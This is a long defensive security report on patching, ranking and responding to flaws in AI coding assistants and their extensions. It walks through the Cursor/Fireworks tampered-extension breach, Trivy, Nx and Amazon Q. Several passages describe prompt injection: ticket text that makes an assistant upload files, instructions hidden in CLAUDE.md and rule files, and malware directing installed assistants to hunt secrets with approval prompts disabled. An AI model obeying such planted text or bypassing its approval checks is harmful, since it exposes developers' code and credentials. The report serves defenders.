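Customers learn about a repair mainly from the maker's *advisory*, a notice that describes the flaw and what to do about it. Suppose Larkspur's maker learned on 1 December that criminals were using the ticket flaw, and released a repair on 10 December. A good advisory might contain the following.

| Part | Entry | What the customer does with it |
|---|---|---|
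| Affected versions | Editor extension 3.9.0 to 4.3.2, on all operating systems | Compares it with the inventory |
| Effect and cause | Text in a connected source can make Larkspur upload project files without asking; prompt injection plus a missing approval check | Judges the danger to its own code |
| Repair | Version 4.4.0 asks before sending files to a new address; restart the editor after updating | Installs it and checks that it is running |
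| Model-side change | A more resistant model has run on the maker's servers since 8 December; versions before 4.4.0 still lack the check | Knows that the update is still necessary |
| Workaround | Turn off web access, or disconnect any source that outsiders can write to | Reduces the danger until the update is in place |
| Signs of exploitation | In use since at least 1 December; look in session logs for uploads to unfamiliar addresses after Larkspur read a ticket | Searches its logs from that date, or earlier |
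| Checks | Reporter retested 4.4.0 on 9 December; older attack blocked on every upload route | Decides how far to rely on the repair |
| Revisions | First published 10 December | Sees whether anything has changed since |

Makers of AI components sometimes don't tell customers which versions to replace. Cursor's first statement on its Git flaw and Claude Code's release notes on Plugin4Shell both omitted this information.

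The entry on the model is unique to AI components and easy to get wrong. If the maker writes only "we have improved our model's resistance", customers may take this for the repair and skip the update. If the maker says nothing, a customer who retests the attack may see it fail and wrongly conclude that an old extension is safe. Laboratories publish some changes to their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October, includes a section on prompt injection among its safety tests. But only the assistant's maker can tell customers which model their assistant was using on a given day.

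Signs of exploitation are difficult to describe when the attack is ordinary text and the assistant acts under the developer's name. The maker can usually describe what the attack would have made the assistant do, such as contacting a new address or editing a settings file, and where the assistant logs these actions. If the assistant doesn't log them, the maker should state this in the advisory, because "we have seen no exploitation" is then much weaker evidence that none occurred.

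Revisions matter because first assessments are often wrong. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), which tracks changes to the CVE record, shows that Microsoft first classified the Copilot bypass as a security feature bypass and scored it 5.7. Microsoft now classifies it as remote code execution and scores it 8.0, because the newer assessment also counts the loss of confidentiality and availability. A company that read the record on the first evening and set it aside as medium severity would have had to check it again to learn that the flaw was more serious.

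## Choosing which updates to install first and how soon

Anyone who rechecks the record of the Copilot bypass has to find time for it among roughly 100,000 others from this year. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. In June, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, still expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, Krebs on Security reported, and more than a thousand in November.

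Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck estimates the share at about 1.4% and has added 1,363 flaws this year to its list of those known to have been exploited, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Attackers use flaws that AI helped to find no more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, in the first half of the year.

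Although the percentage has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has risen, and that number is the better guide to the urgent work. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard of exploitation data, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the number published grows partly when more organisations gain the right to issue CVE IDs. VulnCheck added nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and about 860 in the next four and a half months, more than double the monthly rate. Some of those may be older attacks that the firm has only now confirmed. Still, a user organisation should probably plan for more urgent updates than it had last year, along with many more that can wait.

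### Finding flaws has outrun fixing them

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which many AI components depend on. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
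| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. This figure is hard to interpret because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had assessed or published and confirmed six as low severity. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% rate of confirmed findings also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

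The curl figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. Both numbers can be right, because Anthropic's covers every reported flaw that it knows a maintainer has patched, while VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals details of each finding in stages. The ledger seems to be updated well after flaws are patched. VulnCheck found only 15 newly marked fixes since September, while Anthropic's own total grew by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 when Garrity (2026) examined it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck's conclusion that fixes have almost stopped is too strong, although the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is wide by either count.

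Because of that gap, libraries inside the payments company's assistants and connectors probably contain flaws that somebody has found but nobody has repaired, and no update policy can help with those. The repairs will also arrive in waves as maintainers catch up, mixed in with ordinary feature releases.

In July the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on these problems, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Many said that reports written with AI now look professional even when they are wrong, so sorting them takes longer. Teams had backlogs in validating, fixing and publishing, and several people mentioned burnout. AI saved some work, mainly in drafting records and reproducing flaws, but not enough to offset the extra reports. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people under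 strain had more reason to attend, so the answers can't show how common these backlogs are.

Several speakers argued against alarm over the growing number of disclosed vulnerabilities. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that the CVE Program's purpose is to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list partly means that people are documenting flaws they used to miss. Gamblin also thought that words like "apocalypse" push managers into unhelpful responses. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence showed that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Ray Carney of Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but doesn't settle whether anyone should fix it first.

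That case was sound in July, and most of it still holds. The rise in exploited flaws since then weakens the part that depended on attackers' behavior staying the same.

Chris Nims of Capital One doubted that ranking flaws deserves so much effort. Engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it, and about 80% of the AI-written fixes that Nims discussed needed no changes from a person. Fixing flaws without a long debate works well for a company's own code, where it can release a fix within hours. But users of an AI component usually install whatever the maker sends, so acting quickly also carries the risk that the update itself is malicious.

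### Signals for ranking

The most direct signal is known exploitation. CISA lists flaws that attackers have used in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (*KEV*) catalogue. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal civilian agencies to rank updates by four factors, including whether the flaw is in the catalogue. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains the other three. Two are the SSVC questions about automation and control, which CISA answers for every CVE. For the third, each agency must determine for itself whether outsiders can reach the machine over a routable internet address.

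The answers lead to a deadline of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Deadlines also change with the facts, so an agency may suddenly have three days if CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue.

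This model works well for servers but badly for coding assistants, because exposure depends on whether a machine has a public address. A developer's laptop normally has none, so its assistant counts as unexposed even if it reads tickets from strangers all day. CISA recorded Cursor's GhostApproval flaw as automatable and as giving total control. The deadline for fixing such a flaw is three days on a publicly exposed machine and longer on a laptop. The directive doesn't bind private companies, so they can use a better test of exposure, which is whether an outsider can write anything that the component will read. Larkspur is exposed under that test.

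Exploitation is also harder to detect in an editor assistant than in a model gateway. A gateway is a server whose logs may record an attack, and Infosecurity Magazine lists gateways, agents and workflow tools among the AI products that attackers have exploited. An editor assistant acts under the developer's name, so its absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has attacked it. The catalogue also excludes flaws without a CVE ID, so Plugin4Shell, which had none in September, could not be listed then. Even for ordinary software the catalogue can be late, since attackers had used 23.4% of the flaws on VulnCheck's own list for the first half of 2026 on or before the day the CVE record appeared.

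Predictions of exploitation can fill part of this gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (*EPSS*), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. A security practitioner quoted in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) recommends combining it with CISA's catalogue and local context. EPSS is trained on attacks detected by sensors and on other evidence, such as published exploit code. Few sensors would detect a persuasive sentence in a support ticket, so a low score for a prompt-injection flaw may only reflect a lack of data. Published exploits have also become a less reliable signal. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers now regularly find fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws. The most common reason they reject a GitHub project is that it contains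 no exploit code.

The last signal is reach, meaning what an attacker would gain on this particular machine. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileges, criticises CISA's model for leaving this out. He argues that a flaw that can't lead to higher privileges is harmless in practice, even with a CVSS score of 10. That goes too far for a laptop that holds source code, which an attacker can steal without further privileges. But reach still matters, and the company installing the updates can find it in its own inventory, while neither CISA nor EPSS can supply it.

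Suppose that on 10 December the payments company receives the Larkspur repair and a fix for a flaw scored 9.8 in a test server's model gateway. The server holds no secrets and accepts connections only from the office. Larkspur's flaw is not in CISA's catalogue yet and has too little history for a useful EPSS score. The Larkspur repair should still go first, because the maker reports attacks, customers write the tickets that Larkspur reads, and the token on each laptop can push to 112 repositories.

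When the flaw is in a hosted component, customers can't match any of these signals to a version. They need to know when the maker fixed the flaw and whether anyone used it against them before then. US government customers are getting firmer answers. From 7 December, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers to evaluate and respond to vulnerabilities themselves, and to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. Providers that are late can work under a correction plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose their certification. Other customers may be able to ask for similar terms in a contract.

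### What a day's delay costs

An organisation that ranks its updates well still has to decide how soon to install each one. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a company has 400 developer machines, each of which checks for updates once a day at a random time. If the marketplace removes a malicious extension release after 11.1 hours, about as long as the tampered Claude Code extension stayed available in October, the release reaches about 185 machines (400 × 11.1/24). If the company instead holds every release until it is 24 hours old, the marketplace removes the malicious one before any machine may install it.

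Suppose the release is a genuine security fix. Machines install it an average of 12 hours after publication without the hold and 36 hours after publication with it. Each of the 400 machines therefore keeps the flaw for one more day, which adds 400 × 24 = 9,600 machine-hours of exposure.

The risks of installing at once and of holding a release can both be measured in compromised machines. Suppose one release in 1,000 is malicious. Installing at once would then compromise an average of 185/1,000, or 0.185, of the company's machines per release. The hold adds one day of exposure to whatever the release repairs. It is therefore worth keeping unless that extra day would compromise more than 0.185 machines on average, or about one machine for every five days of delay.

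Most releases fall far below that threshold because they fix no flaw that anyone is attacking. A release that closes a flaw already being exploited at similar companies could easily exceed it. The threshold depends on a guess about how often releases are malicious. If one in 10,000 is, holding a release does more harm than good once the company would expect one compromise in 54 days of delay.

| Policy | Malicious release, live for 11.1 hours | Genuine security fix |
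|---|---|---|
| Install at the next daily check | About 185 machines | No added exposure |
| Hold everything for 24 hours | None | 9,600 added machine-hours |
| Hold, but release security fixes after a two-hour check | None if the check catches it; about 152 machines if it doesn't | 800 added machine-hours |

Installing updates immediately is simple and makes sense for hosted-style tools with little access, or for browsers, whose makers have long experience shipping urgent fixes. But for an assistant with a developer's credentials, it lets anyone who steals the maker's publishing account send a malicious update to as many users as possible.

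A fixed delay protects only against malicious releases that someone discovers in time. If the malicious version had stayed up for 30 hours, 400 × 6/24 = 100 machines would have installed it in the last six. An attacker who knows that customers wait a day can write code that does nothing for two days. The delay also relies on someone else installing or inspecting the release and reporting the problem. Scanning firms do some of this, so the delay would still help if every company waited, but probably less.

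The delay with exceptions does best in the table. Thoughtworks recommends a version of it, with a short review window or staged rollout for most packages and a fast lane for urgent, verified security patches. The fast lane is needed because attackers can exploit a flaw before the delay ends. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Recorded Future puts the average time to exploitation at 24 hours this year, down from 72 hours last year. VulnCheck's median from publication to known exploitation is 80 days. The two firms evidently measure different things, but both find that the time is shrinking. In one case, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded an attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database, though the target was a supermarket refrigeration controller.

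Attackers can abuse the exception by disguising a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Anyone who controls the maker's publishing account can write the release notes, raise the version number and perhaps copy the wording of a real advisory. This works best just after a real flaw becomes public, when customers are waiting for a fix and inclined to hurry. A rule that lets through any release with "security" in its notes would therefore let the attacker compromise 185 machines, as many as with no hold.

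Evidence for an exception has to come from a source that someone who has stolen a publishing account doesn't control. For Larkspur, the named engineer could spend the two hours checking that the advisory on the maker's own security page lists this exact version, that the person who reported the flaw or another outside researcher mentions the same fix, and that the files carry a valid signature where the maker provides one. The signature alone is not enough, because an attacker who has taken over the build system may be able to sign files too. If the maker has published nothing outside the marketplace, Larkspur waits to install the release.

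This rule delays security fixes that makers release without announcing them. Claude Code's release notes did not mention the Plugin4Shell fix, so nobody could have fast-tracked version 2.1.179 as a security fix, and it would have waited the full day. Public databases cannot replace a prompt advisory, because GitHub took about three weeks on average to review recent advisories, far longer than the hold the exception is meant to shorten.

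Staged rollout can reduce the damage when the check fails. If 20 of the 400 machines accept new releases with no waiting period and the others wait a day, the 11.1-hour release reaches about nine machines. Those nine provide a warning only if somebody monitors them. The company should choose machines whose credentials give little access, which rules out those of the senior engineers who like to try new versions first.

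### Confirming that an update took effect

Long delays on a few machines can matter more than the hold. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and the median time to do so was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's report on Verizon's annual study of breaches. If 20 of the 400 machines fail to update and nobody notices for 43 days, they add 20 × 43 × 24 = 20,640 machine-hours, more than twice as many as holding the fix for everyone.

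The first thing to check is which version is running, because an update may not take effect until the editor restarts, as with the repaired Claude Code extension in 2025. The company can ask developers to restart their editors, but it is more reliable to have the management software compare each editor's last start time with the time the update arrived.

Some assistants also depend on a *language server*, a background program that does much of the extension's work. Amazon fixed its GhostApproval flaw in version 1.69.0 of its language server. According to ITPro, the server updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update. If the customer's network settings block the update, Amazon recommends installing the latest version of the plugin. An inventory needs a separate entry for the server, because the plugin's version doesn't show which server version is running. Claude Code, which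 had the same weakness, resolves symbolic links to their real targets from version 2.1.173 onwards.

One laptop may hold several copies of the same component. A developer who uses both VS Code and Cursor has a separate set of extensions in each, and may also have a command-line version. Build jobs and cloud workspaces often start from a saved image, so the old version returns each time until someone rebuilds the image. These copies are easy to miss because no developer sees an update notice for them.

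The payments company should count repaired machines as a share of its full inventory, not just of the machines that answered the query. Laptops don't answer if they are switched off, belong to someone on leave, or have management software that has stopped working. The company should look first at the three laptops that were behind on updates in its November record, since something had already stopped them from updating.

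Version numbers can still mislead, and hosted parts may not have them. In both cases, a harmless test of the repaired behaviour helps. On a few machines, an engineer can ask Larkspur to send an empty file to an address it has never used and check whether the approval prompt appears. The test should use developers' actual settings, since an old permission may suppress the prompt.

Machines that can't be updated yet, because the network blocks the update or a project depends on the old version, need the advisory's workaround. The inventory should show who will recheck them and on what date.

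## Responding when a trusted component turns out to be malicious

Updating a component replaces its files, which is enough if the old version had a flaw that nobody exploited. If a malicious version has run, even briefly, its author may already have the developer's credentials, a way back into the machine, or the means to publish software in the company's name, and installing a clean version does not undo this. In August 2025 attackers published tampered releases of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, and npm removed them within hours. Over the next few days the attackers used the GitHub tokens they had collected to make thousands of private repositories public. A company that updated Nx on the first evening was still exposed if it had not revoked its stolen tokens.

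### From a supplier's key to a tampered extension

The attack on Cursor in October 2026 began at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that Fireworks had exposed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, dates one breach at Fireworks to the beginning of October and another to 24 October, when someone broke in through an outside cloud provider. If the attacker took Cursor's key in the later breach, they reached Cursor's marketplace only five days later.

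The key gave read-only access to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Lazzaroni (2026) points out in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* that this prevented changes to the files but not copying. The files were records of sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which keeps a user's data out of model training. A session record contains much of what the agent read, including settings files and command output, and some of these records still held working, unmasked API keys.

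The attacker used those credentials to enter several online services that Cursor uses internally. A customer's keys wouldn't normally open them, so some of the records probably came from Cursor's own staff. The services held archived source code, support emails, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials, including some that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor's monitoring detected the activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials it knew of. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that by then the attacker had another credential for publishing to the marketplace.

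On 29 October, in an attack that began with a key stolen from Fireworks AI, the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads. The attacker had not broken into Anthropic or Open VSX, the registry that supplies the marketplace, so a developer who checked the publisher's name would have seen the correct one. The copies stayed up from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice*, issued the same day, estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) explains that this figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections.

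Cursor estimates that the attacker obtained session records from under 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode and API credentials from under 0.01% of customers. But one credential with the right permissions was enough for the next step.

### Why remote access mostly failed

The tampered code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the developer had asked Claude Code for anything. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the findings of Phorion, a macOS security firm. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in through SSH, a standard program for controlling another computer. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, which let the attacker reach back into the machine, and set itself to restart after a reboot. Microsoft published its own analysis on 30 October. According to Radar Digital's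 *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), Microsoft found the same attempts at a lasting connection, whose success depended on each machine's permissions and configuration.

The planted key is useful only if the machine's SSH service is running, and turning that service on requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. The attacker also made mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains that on a Mac the code misread a permission error and skipped the step that would have started the service. On Windows, it relied on a Unix program that standard installations don't include.

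Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned against taking much comfort from this. The attacker could get into any affected Mac that already allowed remote login, and into the others if their owners turned it on later. Developers probably use remote login more than most people. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut the connection, but the planted key and the startup files remained on the laptops.

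The code also sent the attacker a description of each machine, including the names of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) that looked like credentials. The attacker chose not to collect their values, though an extension could have. Paz shows in *CursorJacking* that any Cursor extension can read the API keys and session tokens that the editor keeps in an unprotected local database. Cursor replied that users are responsible for defining their trust boundary.

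### Controls at each link

| Link | What the attacker relied on | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Key issued to Fireworks | The key worked for anyone who had it | Short-lived keys that work only from Fireworks' own systems |
| Shared storage | Records from 2025 were still there in October 2026 | Deleting records once training has used them |
| Session records | Some contained unmasked, working API keys | Removing secrets before storage; keys that expire |
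| Internal services | Copied credentials opened them, and more lay inside | A second proof of identity at login; no secrets in support tickets |
| Marketplace cache | One credential could replace a file | Comparing each cached file's hash with the copy in Open VSX |
| Update | Editors installed what the cache served | Checking the maker's signature; holding new releases for a day |
| Laptop | An editor extension could change login settings | Blocking such changes, or alerting someone at once |

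Expiry is probably the easiest of these to implement. If the API keys in the 2025 sessions had stopped working after 90 days, nearly all of them would have been useless by October. The hash comparison is the strongest because it works whichever credential the attacker has stolen, unless that credential also controls the program that does the comparison. Plugin4Shell happened because there was no similar check on the developer's side.

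Cursor's customers controlled only the bottom two rows, but delaying updates by a day would have kept the tampered extension out. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues for monitoring behaviour instead, since "a coding extension planting SSH keys should be caught in seconds". That is reasonable for SSH keys, because an editor extension has little reason to touch them. Monitoring works less well for an agent whose normal work includes reading settings files and contacting outside addresses.

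For suppliers, Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* recommends treating every key issued to an AI provider as a high-value secret, with narrow permissions, monitoring and regular replacement.

### Earlier compromises

| Case | Entry point | Time live | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension for VS Code, July 2025 | An outsider's code entered a release through a build token with too many permissions | About a week | Nearly a million installations of the extension |
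| Nx, August 2025 | A flawed build job exposed the npm publishing token | About four hours | More than 1,000 working GitHub tokens, by Wiz's count |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Credentials that stayed valid after a February breach | About 12 hours | Over 10,000 build workflows |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A publishing token stolen through Trivy | A few hours at most | A package with millions of downloads a day |
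| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | A supplier's key, then credentials in stored data | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users |

The last column mixes counts of people who could have received hostile code with counts of stolen credentials, so it can't be used to rank the cases by damage. The Amazon Q extension had the most installations of any single tool here but apparently did no harm. An attacker had added an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but AWS said a syntax error kept it from running.

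The Nx attackers made more practical use of AI. Their code looked for assistants already installed on the machine, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and told them to search the disk for secrets with approval prompts switched off. Investigators can therefore use the assistant's session history as evidence. LiteLLM, the model gateway, was a good target because a gateway holds the keys for every model provider its users connect to.

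### How Trivy's makers lost it twice

Trivy is a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many companies run automatically on each code change. It isn't an AI component, but it is the clearest example of an incomplete response. Phoenix Security's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* traces the compromise to an automated job that Trivy's developers added to its repository in October 2025. A scanner flagged the job as unsafe on 29 November, but nobody acted. On 28 February 2026, an AI-powered bot exploited the job and took over the repository.

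Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and it missed some. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Aqua's scanner, Trivy. It also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A *tag* is a readable label for a commit, and anyone with enough access can move it to a different commit. Workflows that referred to the component by one of those tags therefore ran the attackers' code, while those pinned to a full commit hash did not. The code copied secrets from the build machine and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

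The second breach spread further than the first. The group used npm tokens it had stolen along the way to infect more than 47 other packages with a worm, which then spread using each new victim's tokens. A credential overlooked in early March had led to a problem for thousands of companies that Aqua had never contacted.

### The response, in order

Suppose Larkspur's maker announces on 16 December that its marketplace served a tampered copy of version 4.4.1 from 08:00 to 19:00 UTC the previous day. Six developers at the payments company had skipped the waiting period and updated by hand. The company's inventory record makes each step of the response faster.

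| Step | What the company does | Entry in the record that saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Disconnects the six laptops and suspends their tokens | Owner: someone with authority to stop work |
| 2. Identify versions and times | Finds every machine that updated in the window | Dated versions; update channel |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Copies the extension, startup files and logs | Commands allowed: what could run without a prompt |
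| 4. Remove planted access | Deletes new keys, startup items and altered instruction files | Plugins, with the commit hashes that someone reviewed |
| 5. Rotate credentials | Replaces everything the laptops could reach, from a clean machine | Credentials reachable |
| 6. Rebuild if in doubt | Reinstalls the system from a known good source | Plugins and settings to restore |
| 7. Check the output | Reviews what the stolen credentials could have changed | The 112 repositories that the token can push to |

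The company should disconnect the infected laptops from the network but leave them switched on, because shutting them down erases what is in memory. Isolation doesn't stop the attacker from using credentials they have already copied, so the company should also suspend the most powerful ones in the first hour. It shouldn't issue replacements yet, because the attacker could steal new tokens from the infected laptops.

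Responders need to identify the affected versions and the time window, but first notices are often incomplete. Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312, so a company that searched only for 2.1.313 on 29 October could have wrongly declared itself clean. Searching for every update within the time window avoids this. The window also needs converting to local time. Cursor's ran through the night and morning in California, but in Germany, where the payments company's developers work, it lasted from 10:27 to 21:35 and covered nearly the whole working day.

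Clean-up scripts, such as the ones Cursor published, delete some of the traces that show whether an attacker got in. Before running one, responders should copy the extension's folder, the list of permitted SSH keys, the startup files and the assistant's session logs. In the Cursor case, Phorion suggested searching SSH logs for logins that came from the machine itself and used the planted key. Such a login means the attacker probably connected, which makes the remaining steps much more urgent. Finding none is reassuring only if the log goes back to the first infection.

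Cursor and Phorion both warned that uninstalling the extension leaves its scripts running. The search for planted access has to include online accounts too. The security firm Knostic found malicious VS Code extensions that plant access in a developer's GitHub account, where it survives uninstalling the extension, revoking its token and changing the password. The payments company therefore has to review each account's SSH keys, authorised applications and recently added members.

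Attackers can also hide instructions in the files that guide AI coding assistants. Phoenix Security describes TrapDoor, a campaign active since May 2026, in which malicious packages write invisible characters into CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rule files to steer the assistants that read them. If a developer cleans a laptop and then copies the old project back, the assistant could pick up the attacker's instructions again. Comparing those files with the reviewed commits in the inventory finds such changes in minutes, while a person reading the files on screen might never see them.

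Responders should replace every credential the component could have read, not just those researchers saw it take. For Larkspur, that means the code-hosting token and the ticket-system key, but also SSH keys, package-registry tokens, model providers' keys and the developer's logged-in sessions. Responders have to replace them from a machine that never ran the tampered version.

Replacing credentials from memory is error-prone. If each of the six laptops can reach 12 credentials, there are 72 to replace, and an engineer who remembers each one with 98% probability has only a 23% chance (0.98⁷²) of remembering them all. The mistakes wouldn't be independent in practice, but Aqua's experience shows how much damage one can do. Ending all of a user's sessions and tokens at once, where a service allows it, is safer than working through a list. For other services, the company can try each old credential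 afterwards to confirm that the service rejects it, and check the service's logs for any use since the first infection.

**Rebuilding is the safer choice if in doubt.** Cursor advised affected users to consider rebuilding their machines. Reinstalling a laptop takes perhaps half a day, which is better than spending a week unsure whether it is still compromised. Rebuilding makes the most sense if the clean-up fails, the logs have gaps, the editor had administrator rights, or the machine can publish software. The company should reinstall from an image older than the attack and restore settings selectively, because restoring a full backup from 16 December would bring the problem back.

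A review of what went out during the compromise should cover the period until the company revoked the last stolen credential, which may be days after the marketplace removed the malicious release. Cursor removed the tampered extension on 29 October, but on 1 November it blocked the last activity it attributed to the attacker. Cursor redeployed its production systems as a precaution, although it found no sign that the attacker had reached them.

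Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes another attacker who used stolen GitHub credentials to push credential-stealing code into tens of thousands of repositories from 10 November. The code ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets to the attacker. The payments company therefore has to check all 112 repositories for changes made from the six developers' accounts, especially changes to build jobs, and ask the developers which ones they recognise.

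The company should sort those changes by when the platform received them, since an author can put any date on a commit. The Trivy attackers copied the original dates and messages onto their forged commits. GitHub still marked the altered releases as "Immutable", apparently because the attackers had locked them in that state. If the company released software built in that period, it should rebuild that software from reviewed code on a clean machine and tell its customers, who then have to go through the same steps from the start.

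### When only the supplier was breached

Some customers in the Cursor case had no infected machine. The attacker had copied session records or support emails containing their credentials, so the only useful steps were to replace those credentials and check for misuse. The same breach at Fireworks affected other companies. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that attackers had taken personal data, including licence numbers.

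Notion, which makes a workspace application, published a timeline showing that it can take days to confirm a leak. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks alerted its partners on 2 November, when the incident seemed to involve only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might have leaked and confirmed the list on 8 November. Notion began telling customers the next day.

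Notion had cut its connection and deleted its files at Fireworks on 3 November. That prevented further copying, but any key that someone had already read in those files would keep working until the service that issued it cancelled it. A company that waited for the supplier's final list would have left its keys working for six more days. It is safer to replace keys at the first notice, starting with any that a developer might have pasted into a chat or an agent might have read from a settings file. The company can find many of these by searching its own copies of the sessions, if its assistant keeps them.

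## Limiting access and deciding how much trust a component has earned

Larkspur and its add-ons will always contain some unknown or unrepaired flaws, so the payments company needs settings that keep the damage tolerable if a planted sentence works or an update turns out to be malicious. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each program gets only the access its task requires. If the company's tools can reach fewer keys, it has fewer to replace after a breach. The principle is harder to apply to an assistant than to an ordinary program because nobody knows in advance which files and services the assistant's tasks will need.

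### Five limits and what they cost

The token on each laptop is the obvious place to start, since it can push to 112 repositories and most developers work in only two or three in a week. If the company replaced it with one that covers a single repository and expires after eight hours, a thief who copied it at a random moment could use it for four hours on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day token. Developers who change a shared library and then every program that uses it would have to request wider access each time. Agents that run over a weekend would need a way to renew their tokens. Short lifetimes do little while hostile code is still on the laptop, because it can copy each new token.

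A stolen key is more harmful when several agents share it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If agents share a key, the company also can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. Thoughtworks would separate everyday development access from production permissions, which is little trouble for most teams but annoying for the few engineers who do both jobs.

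Running Larkspur in a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system and files, limits what hostile code can find. Planted text can still send Larkspur looking for SSH keys, but the developer's home folder is outside the virtual machine. The developer has to install the project's tools a second time, and conveniences stop working until someone makes an exception. Clipboard access is a typical example. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, has since 3 November required users to opt in before text copied inside a sandbox can reach the clipboard of the *host*, the real computer (Docker, 2026).

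The project folder is a much bigger exception. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of an article by Docker, explains that the sandboxes share the live project folder with the host by default. If the agent alters a build script inside the sandbox, the developer may later run it on the host. The developer can instead give the agent its own copy of the project, but then has to fetch the agent's changes before trying them. Similarly, code in the sandbox can't copy an SSH key that stays on the host, but it can have the host use the key for as long as the sandbox runs.

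Restricting network traffic to a list of approved destinations would have blocked the upload in the tester's report, provided the attacker's address wasn't on the list. A typical list contains the model provider, the code-hosting platform and a package registry. When a project needs a source that isn't listed, something breaks and people add the address. Docker warns that a default-deny network with a long list of exceptions is closer to default-allow than it looks. Even a short list can let data out, because some permitted sites accept uploads from anyone with an account.

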